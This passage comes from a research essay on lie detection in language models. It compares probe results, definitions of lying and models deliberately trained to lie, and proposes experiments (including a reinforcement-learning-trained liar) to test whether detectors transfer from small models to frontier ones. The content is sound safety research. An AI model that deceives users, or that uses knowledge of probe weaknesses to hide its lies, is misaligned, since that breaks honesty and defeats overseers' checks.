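Hopkins and colleagues got a far better result by asking a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. Their task differed from detecting trained liars, where results were poor. A large model can recognize many factual lies because it has learned the facts, and a star beside the wrong answer in a transcript gives a useful clue. But when a trained liar replies that it has no information about the user's gender, the reply looks just like an honest one.

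Different definitions of lying explain another part of the disagreement. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite in that context. von Klinski and colleagues compare the statement with what the same model believes as an ordinary assistant, because false information can harm users regardless of what produced it. If a model playing a flat-earther answers that the Earth is round, the answer contradicts the character's beliefs but matches the assistant's. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would rank such answers backwards by the second definition, so the follow-up probe's 0.33 may partly reflect how the researchers defined a lie.

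This can't explain all of the probe's mistakes. In another test, the prompt asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the probe had to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. No character was involved, yet the follow-up probe scored 0.14, apparently because it was detecting whether the model had followed the formatting instruction.

The new probe avoided this mistake because its training examples included instructions to give wrong answers, so the true answer was not always the one that followed instructions. Its success on role-play is encouraging, but nobody has reported testing it on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie.

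Uncertain labels affect all of these comparisons. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their examples with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. They suggest that some supposed lies were reflexes, that role-play may have changed what the model believed, and that a model may be unable to tell why it chose an answer. If the star determined the answer and the model had no access to that fact, the model's explanation was mistaken but not dishonest.

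In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of deception from that of wording by comparing lies and honest answers that used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On most of the models they tested, directions derived from honest and deceptive personas mainly followed a reply's wording and didn't separate the lies from the honest answers. The researchers then built a direction from the difference between questions a model can answer and questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

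In Al Zami and colleagues' experiment, the known and unknowable questions differed in topic and form, so a classifier that read only the text could tell them apart 95% of the time. With invented biographies, an experimenter could avoid this problem by choosing at random which people to leave out of the training text. Questions about the included and omitted people would then differ only in the names.

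### Differences that could block transfer

A detector that passed such a test in an invented world might still fail on a frontier model, for several reasons that researchers could examine one at a time.

Ravfogel and colleagues' small models each learned a single relation, whereas a pretrained model has learned thousands that depend on one another. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by dividing a fixed number of facts among one, four or sixteen relations, some of which follow from others. They would fit a probe on one relation and test it on the rest. If its accuracy fell as relations were added, a probe's success on birthplaces alone would be poor evidence about larger models.

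Errors in natural text also differ from those in invented worlds, because people share some mistakes widely and make others individually. An experimenter could give each invented person one popular wrong birthplace and raise its share of the errors in steps, keeping everything else the same. This would show when a truth signal no longer marks the popular mistake as false. Planting the same facts and errors in web text would then test whether the result holds in a model that also learns from natural language.

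The further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant may also change how it represents its own statements. The follow-up probe did worse on trained liars, which makes this a serious possibility. Researchers could test it in the world with four speakers by teaching the liar's behaviour to three copies of a model, one through the original training text, one through later fine-tuning, and one through reinforcement learning that rewards the model when the hearer ends up with a false belief. All three would have learned the same birthplaces and would tell the same lies, so a detector that worked only on the first copy would be responding to how the model learned to lie.

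Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which small models trained on biographies don't do. *It's All Training* tests the effect of this directly by retraining its 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers without the written reasoning. The model's score on TruthfulQA fell by 9.1 points, while its factual recall fell by only 0.5. Written reasoning can therefore affect a model's truthfulness without much changing what it can recall.

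To study lie detection, researchers could train one version of the four-speaker model to write private notes before each answer and another to answer directly. In a third version, the liar's notes would contain the same false birthplace as his answer. Detectors that read the notes should fail on that version. If probes also failed on it, they probably relied on the true birthplace appearing in the first version's notes.

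The hardest difference to reproduce is that pretrained models' training text includes a great deal about deception, such as novels about swindlers, police interviews and research on lie detectors. A pretrained model might use these ideas when it lies, and might represent its behaviour as lying, while a small model has at most learned when one speaker's answers are wrong. LittleLearner's method suggests a test. Researchers could filter deception out of a large corpus, train one model on what remains and a control on the unfiltered text, and then teach both to tell the same lies about planted facts. If a detector worked only on the control, it would depend on ideas that a small invented world doesn't supply. The existing elementary-school corpus wouldn't be suitable for this test, since children's stories are full of tricks and lies.

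### What a small model can still refute

Given these differences, a detector's success on a small model is weak evidence that it will work on a frontier one. A failure can be more informative, because one counterexample can refute a general claim about a method.

In the earlier experiments, the models trained on single biographies showed that a model isn't necessarily concealing a fact that it can complete but not state when asked. The board-game models showed that information isn't necessarily missing when a sparse autoencoder finds no feature for it. Both counterexamples hold whether or not these small models resemble GPT-5.

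A defender of the method can reply by narrowing the claim, for example to sufficiently capable models, and this is sometimes reasonable. All four of Cooney and colleagues' detectors tended to do better on prompted lies in more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. A detector that failed on a model with a few million parameters might have failed because the model was too weak. But the narrower claim needs its own evidence from capable models, and its defender should be able to name the difference that matters so that someone can test it.

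When errors take many forms, a model of any size can reach high pair accuracy just by matching frequencies, so a high score alone doesn't show that a frontier model prefers the truth.
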